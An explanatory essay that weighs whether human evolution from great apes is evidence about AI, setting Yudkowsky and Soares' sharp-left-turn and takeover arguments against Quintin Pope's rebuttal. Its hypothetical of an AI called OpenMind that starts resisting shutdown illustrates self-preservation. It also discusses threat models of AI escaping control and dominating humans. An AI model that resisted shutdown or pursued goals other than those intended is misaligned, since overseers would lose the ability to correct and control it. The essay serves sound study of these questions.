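# Does human evolution from great apes provide evidence about how AI development will turn out?

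## The human lineage and three conclusions drawn from it about AI

Humans are great apes, and the only ones to have developed farming, writing and industry. Natural selection made them far more capable than their relatives, and did so quickly by evolutionary standards. Humans pursue many things besides spreading their genes, and the survival of the other apes now depends largely on human decisions. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent, and think that training ever more capable AI systems might have similar results. Critics reply that human capability had causes that AI development lacks, so little or nothing about AI follows from the human case. Judging between these views requires an outline of human origins, a rough idea of how developers make an AI model, and a definition of evidence.

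### Apes and their common ancestor

The great apes, or hominids, are the orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and humans. Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an earlier ape that was neither. Hominins are all the species on the human branch since it split from the chimpanzee branch, including extinct ones. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates that split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The gorilla branch split off earlier, 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. Estimates still vary. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, a genetic study of much the same species, puts the human–chimpanzee split at about 7 million years ago.

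Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lineages split, so a living chimpanzee is only a rough stand-in for the common ancestor, and how rough depends on the body part. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, compared more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimbs and found only four minor changes on the chimpanzee side since that split. They found none in bonobos since bonobos and chimpanzees separated some 2 million years ago, so they prefer the bonobo as a model. Living chimpanzees have short thumbs relative to their fingers, but the common ancestor probably had longer ones, according to the archaeologist Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. If so, the chimpanzee hand has changed since the split. Morimoto, Nakatsukasa and colleagues (2018), in *Femoral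 ontogeny in humans and great apes*, report that the thigh bones of chimpanzees and gorillas grow along different paths although the two animals move about in similar ways. They say the form of the shared ancestor is still debated.

Behaviour leaves fewer traces than bone, so most of the evidence about how our ancestors behaved comes from living apes. Fieldworkers at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began a study in 1960, found that wild chimpanzees make and use tools, hunt in groups and share meat (*Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*). Since humans do all this too, the simplest guess is that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees did some of it, and that the first hominins probably used tools.

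### A short timeline

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.5–6.3 million | Human and chimpanzee branches separate |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 2.0–1.5 million | First marked growth in brain volume |
| More than 1 million | First use of fire |
| 700,000–10,000 | Second marked growth in brain volume |
| About 600,000 | Stone tools become too complex for one person to invent alone |
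| About 415,000 | Oldest evidence of people lighting fires |
| About 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* appears |
| About 12,000 | Farming begins |
| About 5,000 | Writing begins |
| About 250 | Industry begins to run on coal |

Several rows in this table are less certain than they look. The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, but the record is sparse, and Key thinks hominins were almost certainly flaking stone earlier. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* points out that the only hominins known from that time had brains no bigger than those of living African apes. On present evidence, then, stone tools came before hominin brains grew larger.

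The term "control of fire" covers several achievements spread over about a million years. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) identified burnt animal bones deep inside a South African cave, in a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. They think hominins took fire from natural blazes, carried it into the cave and tended it until it went out. A site in Israel from about 800,000 years ago shows repeated burning on the same spots, which suggests hearths. Lighting a fire at will is harder to prove. The best early evidence comes from Barnham in eastern England, where excavators found baked soil, fire-cracked handaxes and two pieces of pyrite, a spark-making mineral that is rare in the area. According to Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025), the next oldest evidence is about 350,000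 years younger.

### Was there a jump?

Whether this history contains a sudden leap depends a good deal on what one plots.

Brain volume is the usual measure. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a rise from about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins to a mean of 1,499 in *Homo sapiens* of the late Old Stone Age, a fourfold increase over some seven million years. Specialists disagree about the pattern of growth. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, pooled 233 fossils from fourteen earlier studies and averaged them in blocks of 100,000 years. He found two long standstills and the two periods of growth shown in the table. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, accounted for body mass and how the species are related. They found no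 such bursts and concluded that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in the later ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gingerich measured absolute volume and Püschel and colleagues measured volume relative to the body.

Gingerich also shows that the measured rate of change depends strongly on the time scale. From one generation to the next, brain volume typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is ordinary for living animals in the wild. Averaged over the whole 3.2 million years, the rate was about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times slower, because most of the short-term changes cancelled out. Even a "burst" of 500,000 years lasted around 20,000 generations.

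The change in pace is sharper for stone tools. They show no sign of steady improvement for well over a million years after the first ones, according to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, which adds that orangutans can produce similar tools unprompted if someone supplies the right stones. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. To estimate what is possible without cumulative culture, the stock of knowledge and techniques that each generation learns and improves on, they also looked at tools made by other primates, by human beginners and by random flaking. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the counts: one to six steps until 1.8 million years ago, four to seven until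 about 600,000 years ago, and five to eighteen after that. The maximum rose by one step in more than a million years, then by eleven in the period after 600,000 years ago. These counts cover only stone tools, and most of what hominins made of wood or hide has rotted away.

Population and energy use turn upward later still, and far more steeply. A few million people were alive when farming began, about one billion in 1800, and more than eight billion today. World energy use has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1800. On a graph covering the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the population line is almost flat for the first 96 per cent of the span, and the energy line turns up only in the last thousandth. A logarithmic time scale, on which each tenfold span of years takes up the same width, can make an accelerating history look like steady progress. *Burn Selection*, a paper on fire and human evolution,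 uses such a scale for its history of fire technology because more of the innovations fall in recent millennia than in the millions of years before.

Brain volume did not grow during this steepest stretch. Gingerich finds that it has shrunk slightly since the end of the last ice age. So anyone who claims that humans "jumped" has to say what jumped, and the possibilities (brain size, language, accumulated culture) have different implications for AI.

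### Natural selection, learning and AI training

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, some of the differences pass to offspring through genes, and some of those heritable differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Genes that help their carriers reproduce then become more common, without anyone having to intend it. Key gives an example from the Stone Age. In experiments, people with longer fingers and a stronger grip cut more efficiently with stone flakes. In a population that depended on such flakes for food, people with those hands would on average have left more descendants, so later generations would have had hands better suited to the work. They might then have relied on tools even more, which would have strengthened the selection.

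Natural selection tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success, relative to others, in spreading copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton put this into a formula in 1964. A gene for helping kin spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. By this rule, a gene for giving up one child so that a full sister can raise three more would spread.

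Within-lifetime learning changes the connections among a person's nerve cells but not their genes. Key describes an experiment in which the wiring between two brain regions changed measurably as people practised Stone Age toolmaking. Their children would not inherit those changes and could acquire the skill only by being taught or by watching, which is how culture accumulates.

A current AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Developers make one in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the network receives enormous quantities of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training program measures the error, which is large when the network gave the actual next word a low probability. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have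 reduced the error, and moves the weight a small distance in that direction: new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, over trillions of words.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and its attempts are scored by a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers choose what to score, but they do not write a goal into the network by hand. They keep whatever weights scored well, much as natural selection kept whatever genes left copies. The weights normally stay fixed after training, though a model can still learn a new task from instructions and examples in the text it is given.

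Human evolution produced a two-level optimisation, in which an outer search process, natural selection, shaped an inner learner, the brain, that pursues ends of its own. Writers disagree about whether AI training has the same structure. Some compare gradient descent to natural selection and others compare it to learning within a single brain, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from this difference.

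### Speed, motives and standing

People draw up to three conclusions about AI from human origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, draw all three.

The conclusion about speed is that AI capability may increase suddenly. Hominins made simple tools for more than two million years and then, within a small fraction of that time, went from handaxes to spacecraft. AI systems might likewise improve modestly for a while, then very fast once they pass some threshold, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

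The conclusion about motives is that training may give an AI goals other than those its makers intended, a failure called misalignment. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, yet people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and eat more sugar than is good for them. If selection failed to give humans its own "goal", AI training might fail in the same way.

The third conclusion, about standing, is that AI may come to dominate humans as humans dominate other apes. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but human decisions determine how much forest they keep, and few of those decisions have involved hatred of chimpanzees. What happens to humans could similarly come to depend on the decisions of a more capable AI, even if it had no hostility toward them.

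None of the three conclusions follows from the others. For example, an AI could improve slowly and still end up with the wrong goals, or improve very quickly and remain obedient.

### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

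Suppose someone in a windowless office thinks the odds of rain outside are 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance. A colleague walks in with an umbrella. If the colleague brings one on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry days, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, and the odds rise to 4 to 4, an even chance. But if the colleague carries an umbrella every day, the ratio is 1, and the umbrella is no evidence of rain even though it seems to fit with it.

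The conclusion about speed treats the late surge in human capability as evidence that AI will surge too. If learning systems in general tend to take off past some threshold, both surges are to be expected, and the human one raises the odds of an AI one. If the human surge came from something peculiar to one lineage of primates, it would have been about as likely whether or not AI surges, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio could also be a value such as 1.2 or 2, and it may differ for the conclusions about motives and standing.

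## The case that human evolution is a warning about AI

In 2013 Yudkowsky used human origins to argue about how fast AI could improve. He reasoned that because hominin brains kept growing, intelligence may be easier to improve than sceptics think. Since 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares have used the same history mainly to argue about AI's motives. They claim that a trained mind can become far more capable without keeping to the goals its training rewarded.

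### Growing brains and the returns on thinking

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much thinking power a mind would gain in each round of redesign by using what it already has to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He called this gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

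For comparison he uses *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. Below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first working reactor, at the University of Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. In a bomb it is around 2.3. Similarly, an AI would soon stall if its efforts at self-improvement returned less than it put in, and would improve explosively if they returned a good deal more.

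Human evolution is a clue to how much intelligence a mind gains from further work on improving it. Let *X* be the total work that has gone into improving a mind, and *I* the resulting intelligence. Natural selection does this work at a fairly steady rate, so if *I* rises in proportion to *X*, the intelligence of a lineage under selection grows linearly. An AI that improves itself does the work at a rate proportional to its intelligence (d*X*/d*t* ∝ *I*), so under the same assumption *I* grows exponentially. But if *I* rises only with the logarithm of *X*, each further gain takes longer than the last, even when the AI does the work.

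Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record counts against a curve that flattens like the logarithm. Selection took less time to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin with an ape-sized brain, to *Homo erectus*, rather than ten times as long. This argument assumes that the two periods brought similar amounts of mental improvement. Yudkowsky's admittedly rough evidence is that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. Püschel and colleagues' finding that brains grew faster in the later species is consistent with his view, but the long standstills Gingerich describes fit it less well.

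However, he does not treat brain size as a measure of intelligence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but most of the difference between the species probably lies in the brain's algorithms. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, the process would probably have taken much less time.

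Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth depends on how bodies divide their energy. A body has a limited supply, and selection tends to divide it so that one more calorie adds about as much to fitness in one organ as in another. If a calorie did more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals whose bodies moved energy into immunity would leave more descendants, until the advantage disappeared. The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the total. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink, much as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting after they buy efficient bulbs. If more thinking would bring a large benefit, the brain should grow, because each calorie it uses now supports more thinking. Economists call this second outcome the Jevons paradox. Hominin brains grew,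 so Yudkowsky infers that better neural algorithms raised the marginal fitness return on brain tissue, the gain from adding slightly more of it.

That conclusion is about fitness, and only indirectly about intelligence. For selection to favor larger brains, they have to improve thinking, and better thinking has to lead to more descendants. The fossil record of brain growth shows only the combined effect. Yudkowsky accepts that this growth provides almost no quantitative evidence about how intelligence scales with brain size. But it does rule out the idea that every large gain in intelligence requires a hundredfold increase in hardware, and it makes sharply falling returns during the period of growth unlikely.

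Other explanations are possible even on this modest reading. If meat or cooking made energy easier for hominins to get, they could have sustained more brain tissue with less benefit per calorie. Competition among hominins could also have let a small mental advantage produce far more offspring than its value for solving problems would explain. Yudkowsky concedes a version of this point for sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter, and adds that an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward.

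He uses population genetics to set a lower limit on the returns. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, that means a 6 per cent chance and about 875 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, they would have spread ever more slowly, and most would have vanished. He also asks why only one species occupies the human niche. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has used poison to get far ahead of all the others. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, he would expect close rivals to be catching up with humans.

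Extending the argument from natural selection to AI developers depends on how hard advances in intelligence are for each. Yudkowsky expects each advance to be easier for engineers than it was for selection, because engineers can picture a whole design and plan toward it, while selection keeps only what works at each stage. This limit on selection is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture and the distinctively human part is a small addition.

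The rival explanation he takes most seriously is that humans made a one-time gain. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on knowledge through language, so perhaps most of the gap between the species comes from crossing a threshold beyond which knowledge accumulates. Since that threshold can be crossed only once, an AI might get no comparable gain from a better brain. He answers that humans may have only just crossed it, and that AIs able to copy themselves and hand over complete skills would be far beyond it. He admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute such thresholds, so his answer depends on what AIs could do that people cannot.

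### Why capability might spread further than goals

Whether a fast-improving AI would be dangerous depends on its goals, a subject Yudkowsky mostly set aside in 2013. Goals are central to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he first posted in June 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people can. *AGI Ruin* gives a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone if developers build it by anything like current methods. Ten days later, Soares restated part of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* and called the danger a "sharp left turn". In a sharp left turn, an AI's general capability suddenly increases, but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intended, fails to carry over.

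Both of them begin with the narrow test that natural selection applied, which was inclusive genetic fitness. In machine-learning terms, this was the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and it was about as simple and exact as a loss function can be.

But selection could act only on what the animals did, not on why they did it. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, because they could not reason about how a meal affects the number of their descendants. Yudkowsky made the same point in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he wrote that such reasoning is highly abstract and that people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. So selection produced separate appetites that usually led to children in the places where hominins lived.

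General reasoning evolved as a by-product. Natural selection never favored hominins for being good at rocket engineering, but the habits of mind that helped them track animals or outwit rivals also worked on problems nobody had yet met, eventually including Moon landings. Yudkowsky's explanation is that good reasoning has the same fairly simple core structure in any orderly environment, so a process that improves reasoning in enough places will tend to produce that structure.

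The crucial step is his claim that experience corrects false beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct goals. Someone who is wrong about where the water is goes thirsty, whatever they wanted it for. False beliefs cause failures in almost any pursuit, and those failures push a learner or a lineage toward the truth. In his phrase, reality "hits back". Nothing comparable corrects a goal that has matched the training target in every situation so far but departs from it elsewhere. As long as wanting sex and wanting descendants led to the same behaviour, selection could not favour the second. Soares compares good reasoning to a well into which many different kinds of training slide. But a system can reason well in pursuit of many different goals, and no equally strong pull draws it toward the one its makers intended.

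When circumstances changed, human capability carried over but fitness-seeking did not. People invented contraception, and those who came to understand genetic fitness did not start pursuing it. Soares notes that intelligent people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but show no such eagerness to replace the enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

Yudkowsky considers the timing of this failure part of the warning. He describes a human takeoff, or rapid rise in capability, of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in. Later still, contraception and much other new technology arrived within a short time, and many of the old links between desire and reproduction failed at once. Anyone who had checked before then would have found people having children at a healthy rate. If AI follows the same course, tests on weaker systems will look reassuring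 until a failure could be fatal.

Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations. Its staff teach the system to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas well, and they conclude that alignment is easy. When the system later becomes much more capable, its problem-solving methods still work, but it starts to resist being switched off, because nearly any goal is easier to reach if it keeps running. Soares would find little reassurance in its earlier good behaviour. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but sees no reason in this to think that a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to replace hunger with the deliberate pursuit of fitness.

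Soares acknowledges that an argument of this kind is hard to test in advance, which he calls inconvenient. He says he might change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain capability thresholds without any sharp turn.

The sharp left turn does not depend on recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of the 2013 paper. Soares notes that humans outstrip every other animal even though they can neither understand nor rewrite their own brains. He illustrates how sudden the gain was with airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, which all rose sharply because of humans. These are weak measures of a jump in intelligence, since flying machines appeared thousands of years after brains had stopped growing. Soares acknowledges the objections that culture explains the gain and that selection is an unintelligent optimiser, but he declines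 to argue further there. His case for sudden gains in AI is therefore less developed than his case that goals would fail to keep up with them.

### Ice cream, sucralose and children

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Their main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They make the comparison with natural selection in chapter four, "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats this comparison as their primary reason for thinking that alignment by gradient descent will fail.

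Their examples are mostly about food and sex. In his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson picks out ice cream, the sweetener sucralose, contraception and the peacock's tail. Sweetness once marked food that was rich in energy, so a taste for it helped hominins survive. Ice cream still supplies the energy, but in amounts that now do harm. People buy sucralose because it satisfies the taste for sweetness with practically none of the energy that made the taste useful.

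These cases are meant to show that a mind need not want what its training selected for, and that even someone who knows the training will have great difficulty predicting what it will want instead. Hanson doubts that prediction from past training is that hard. But Yudkowsky's point is about predicting details. An observer who knew what nutrients early humans needed might have predicted a passion for raw bear fat with honey and salt, which is roughly right about the ingredients, but would have failed to predict ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar error about a powerful AI would be enough for disaster.

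A common reply is that plenty of people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and did not try. And what parents love is the child, not the DNA. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving the child's personality intact and preventing every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once it had proved safe, nearly all parents would welcome it. An AI that cared about friendliness only as people care about genetic fitness might likewise end up with something that satisfied it and that no human would recognise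 as friendly. (Whether human desires really amount to a failure by selection's standard is a separate dispute.)

The supplement also contains their fullest answer to the objection that natural selection and gradient descent are too different to compare. In 2022 Yudkowsky had dismissed this objection, predicting that people would "rationalize" their way out of the warning by saying that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. But in 2025, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, he and Soares called the bottleneck the most important difference they knew of. Selection has to encode everything it builds in a genome of about three billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly.

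They argue that the difference makes matters worse. A small genome cannot hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that make an animal a real friend are a simple way to make it look like a good one, so selection sometimes produced real friendship. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of conversational patterns and is under much less pressure to take that shortcut. *Human Values Are Contingent* adds a guess about empathy. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a model, and this may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI does not start with a similar body or brain, so it has to learn about human pain as an outsider.

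Yudkowsky and Soares treat humans' failure to pursue genetic fitness as evidence about AI, but they don't treat human kindness the same way, because evolution and AI training work differently. They can defend this because kindness is one specific outcome among very many, while failure includes every outcome except pursuing the goal that was selected or trained for. Two processes could differ in almost every detail and still both fail. But this defence works only if training normally fails in this way, which the human case was supposed to help show.

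### Evidence for a law, or an illustration of one

These arguments use human evolution in two ways, as evidence for a general law and as an illustration of a law that rests on theory. Yudkowsky sometimes does both in a single sentence. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that the mismatch between training target and resulting goals "is what happened in the only case we know about", which treats human evolution as evidence, and then that there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect it again, which makes it an illustration.

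In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist treats human evolution as evidence because humans are our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. This argument works only if humans really have stopped pursuing what selection favoured, and did so because of something that selection shares with AI training, such as rewarding behaviour without specifying motives. It also requires that one case be enough to shift the odds.

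How much human evolution tells us about AI depends on whether the same cause operates in both, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that under a general law of mismatch, a trained mind ends up with the wrong goals 95 per cent of the time, and that without such a law it does so half the time. The human outcome then favours the law by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, which would raise even odds to about 66 per cent. But suppose that selection causes mismatches because it works blindly through genes, and that gradient descent does not work this way. This hypothesis also makes the human outcome 95 per cent likely, so the likelihood ratio between it and the general law is 1, and the outcome favours neither. Quintin Pope holds a view of this second kind, and disputes the inference to AI in his essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*

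A single case can refute a claim that something never happens, without any such calculation. Anyone who believes that enough training on a simple target always produces a mind that wants that target has to explain why people want things other than the reproductive success evolution selected for. Yudkowsky uses the human case against that belief, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* grants that goals can differ from the criterion that selected them. The disagreement is over how often this happens and whether it will happen in AI.

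Much less has to be true of human evolution if it only illustrates the argument. A commenter on that same essay gives the underlying argument without mentioning evolution. Optimising a system with very many adjustable parts until its error is low does not reveal how it got there, so nobody can safely infer from the low error alone how the system will behave in conditions unlike its training. The sharp left turn follows only if capable AIs will meet such conditions, their good reasoning will survive the change, and nothing in training will have fixed their goals equally firmly. These are all claims about AI, so revising the whole biological account of human motives would not affect them. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review on the forum LessWrong, interprets Soares this way, as describing a mechanism that could produce the failure and not simply reporting that capability has outrun alignment before.

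Yudkowsky has often said that he prefers to reason from mechanisms rather than parallels. In the 2013 paper, he urged researchers to look for the underlying causes of growth in intelligence rather than analogies with supposedly similar historical events. In 2025, he and Soares warned readers against loose biological analogies but recommended using narrow ones carefully to build intuition.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects to using the comparison as an illustration. It argues that a comparison close enough to teach people how AI works should also be close enough to prove the conclusion, and that a looser one gives readers a false sense of understanding. This is too strict, since an example can make a possibility clear without showing that it is likely. The objection does apply to readers who already accept the theory and become more confident because the story of ice cream and contraception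 is vivid. The story should not make them more confident unless the cause of the mismatch in humans is also present in AI training. The theory in turn depends on whether developers can correct an AI's goals during training, since nothing corrected the goals of apes.

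## The case that it is no evidence because the causes differ

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published in April 2023, Quintin Pope accepts that human capability jumped and that people don't pursue genetic fitness. But he thinks both happened because of a peculiarity of natural selection that no AI developer would copy, so neither is evidence about AI. Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast that June and introduced him as a doctoral student at Oregon State University and a leading researcher in shard theory, whose researchers look for what AI training has in common with how people learn over a lifetime. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the essay a $50,000 first prize that September in a contest for writing about AI.

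### Learning that dies with the learner

In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies. Natural selection changes the species' genes very slightly, and the next generation starts learning almost from nothing. Human children have a better start because culture passes on part of what earlier generations learned. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a new network on the outputs of an older one.

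Brains learn much faster than selection changes genes, so as long as individuals died without passing on what they had learned, an enormous amount of learning was lost. Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but that this made little difference to what the species could do until learning began to accumulate across generations. After that, the species could progress at something closer to the speed at which brains learn, which would look like a sudden jump even without any sudden improvement in brains.

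Pope wrote that genes are the only channel between generations in other animals, which is false if taken literally. Commenters pointed out that many birds and mammals learn from their parents, and that beavers leave dams to their descendants. Pope answered that these channels are already full. Suppose a young animal can learn ten useful tricks from its mother and no more. Its lineage will always be ten tricks ahead of one in which mothers teach nothing, but it will still improve only as fast as its genes do. If each generation can pass on more than it received, learning adds to the rate of improvement as well. So Pope can admit that animals have traditions, as long as human culture is open-ended and theirs are not. (Whether culture is really what set humans apart is a separate dispute.)

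### A billion steps to one

Pope estimates the size of the waste by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, which gives 1.26 billion updates per person (he rounds this to 1.2 billion), while natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that is still equivalent to 126,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

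This treats a brain update and a step of selection as comparable units, which they may not be. Half a second of looking at a wall may teach a brain nothing useful, whereas one round of selection can change the frequency of many genes across a population. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, because the brain seems to have a stronger learning method, but he has no measurement of this. The figure of one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. And much of people's learning repeats what everyone else has to learn, such as how to walk or recognise a face, so it adds nothing to their shared knowledge.

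The conclusion that culture outpaces genes can hold even if these numbers are far off. If one step of selection did as much as a thousand brain updates, culture would still be more than a hundred times faster. The two would advance at the same speed only if about one update in a billion survived.

The same arithmetic less easily explains why the change would be sudden. If the share of learning that survived rose slowly from one part in a billion to one in 10,000 over a million years, the lineage would have accelerated gradually. Pope's figures include neither the date of the change nor its duration.

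In a later reply to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the essay, Pope wrote of a sudden release of about nine orders of magnitude of optimisation power, which is a factor of a billion rather than 100,000. The billion is roughly how many updates the brain makes for each step of natural selection. Pope divides it by 10,000 to account for the learning that culture fails to preserve, which gives his estimate that humans progressed about 100,000 times faster once culture preserved the rest. He therefore overstates his own estimate when he writes as if culture released all nine orders of magnitude.

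### Why AI training has no such reserve

A developer who wanted to copy evolution would start a large number of networks from scratch, train each for a billion steps, use the results to make one small change to the design, delete all the networks and begin again. Pope agrees that this process would inevitably produce a sharp left turn as soon as the networks could pass something useful to their successors. But it would be an extremely wasteful way to build a capable AI, so nobody does it.

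Developers put most of their computing into one large model. They choose its size and the amount of data using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs that predict how far the error will fall as computing grows. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning of the model's design and training used as much computing as the final run. He thinks developers have already made the change that humans made with culture, because they spend their resources on the learner and keep what it learns.

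AI researchers have tried two-level optimisation too. One method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop than in its outer one, far below evolution's ratio of a billion. Later researchers removed almost all the inner computing and got about the same performance.

Developers generally train each new model from scratch, so they discard some of the work that went into earlier ones. Pope replies that there is little to recover, because each leading model uses several times more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth of the new model's computing. Reusing all of it perfectly would be like having 11 per cent more computing. If each model used only twice as much as the last, perfect reuse would be like having double the computing, which is still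 a small gain compared with what Pope thinks humans got from culture.

This calculation covers only the computing used in training. A model may also learn things during use that are lost when the session ends. Such losses were small compared with training when Pope wrote, but his argument would need revising if models came to do much of their learning this way.

### From a different cause to no evidence

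Pope concludes from this difference that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then we have no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop. He excludes it both as evidence and as an "illustrative example".

The argument's claim about evidence follows an ordinary rule. Someone who sees a colleague arrive with an umbrella may suspect rain, but should drop that inference on learning that the umbrella is a prop for a play that evening. The explanation "screens off" the umbrella from the weather, meaning that the umbrella is no longer evidence of rain once we know why the colleague has it.

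In Pope's own example, engineers are trying to build very reliable cars, and none of their prototypes has ever exploded. Someone warns them that cars tend to explode once they become powerful enough, citing an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes did. The engineers discover that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and fit its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid the problem by not using landmines, and they have no reason to suspect that cars in general tend to explode.

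He adds that the wrong lesson could do harm. Ordinary cars can catch fire in a crash, so engineers have to design fuel tanks carefully. But if they studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes, they might conclude that the main danger was flying metal and put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from igniting. Someone who prepares for AI by studying the human jump could similarly guard against the wrong failure.

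The example works because nobody can doubt what a landmine does. The cause of the human jump is much less certain, because people have to infer it from bones, stone tools and comparisons with living animals. Pope's conditional may well be right, but its first condition is still uncertain.

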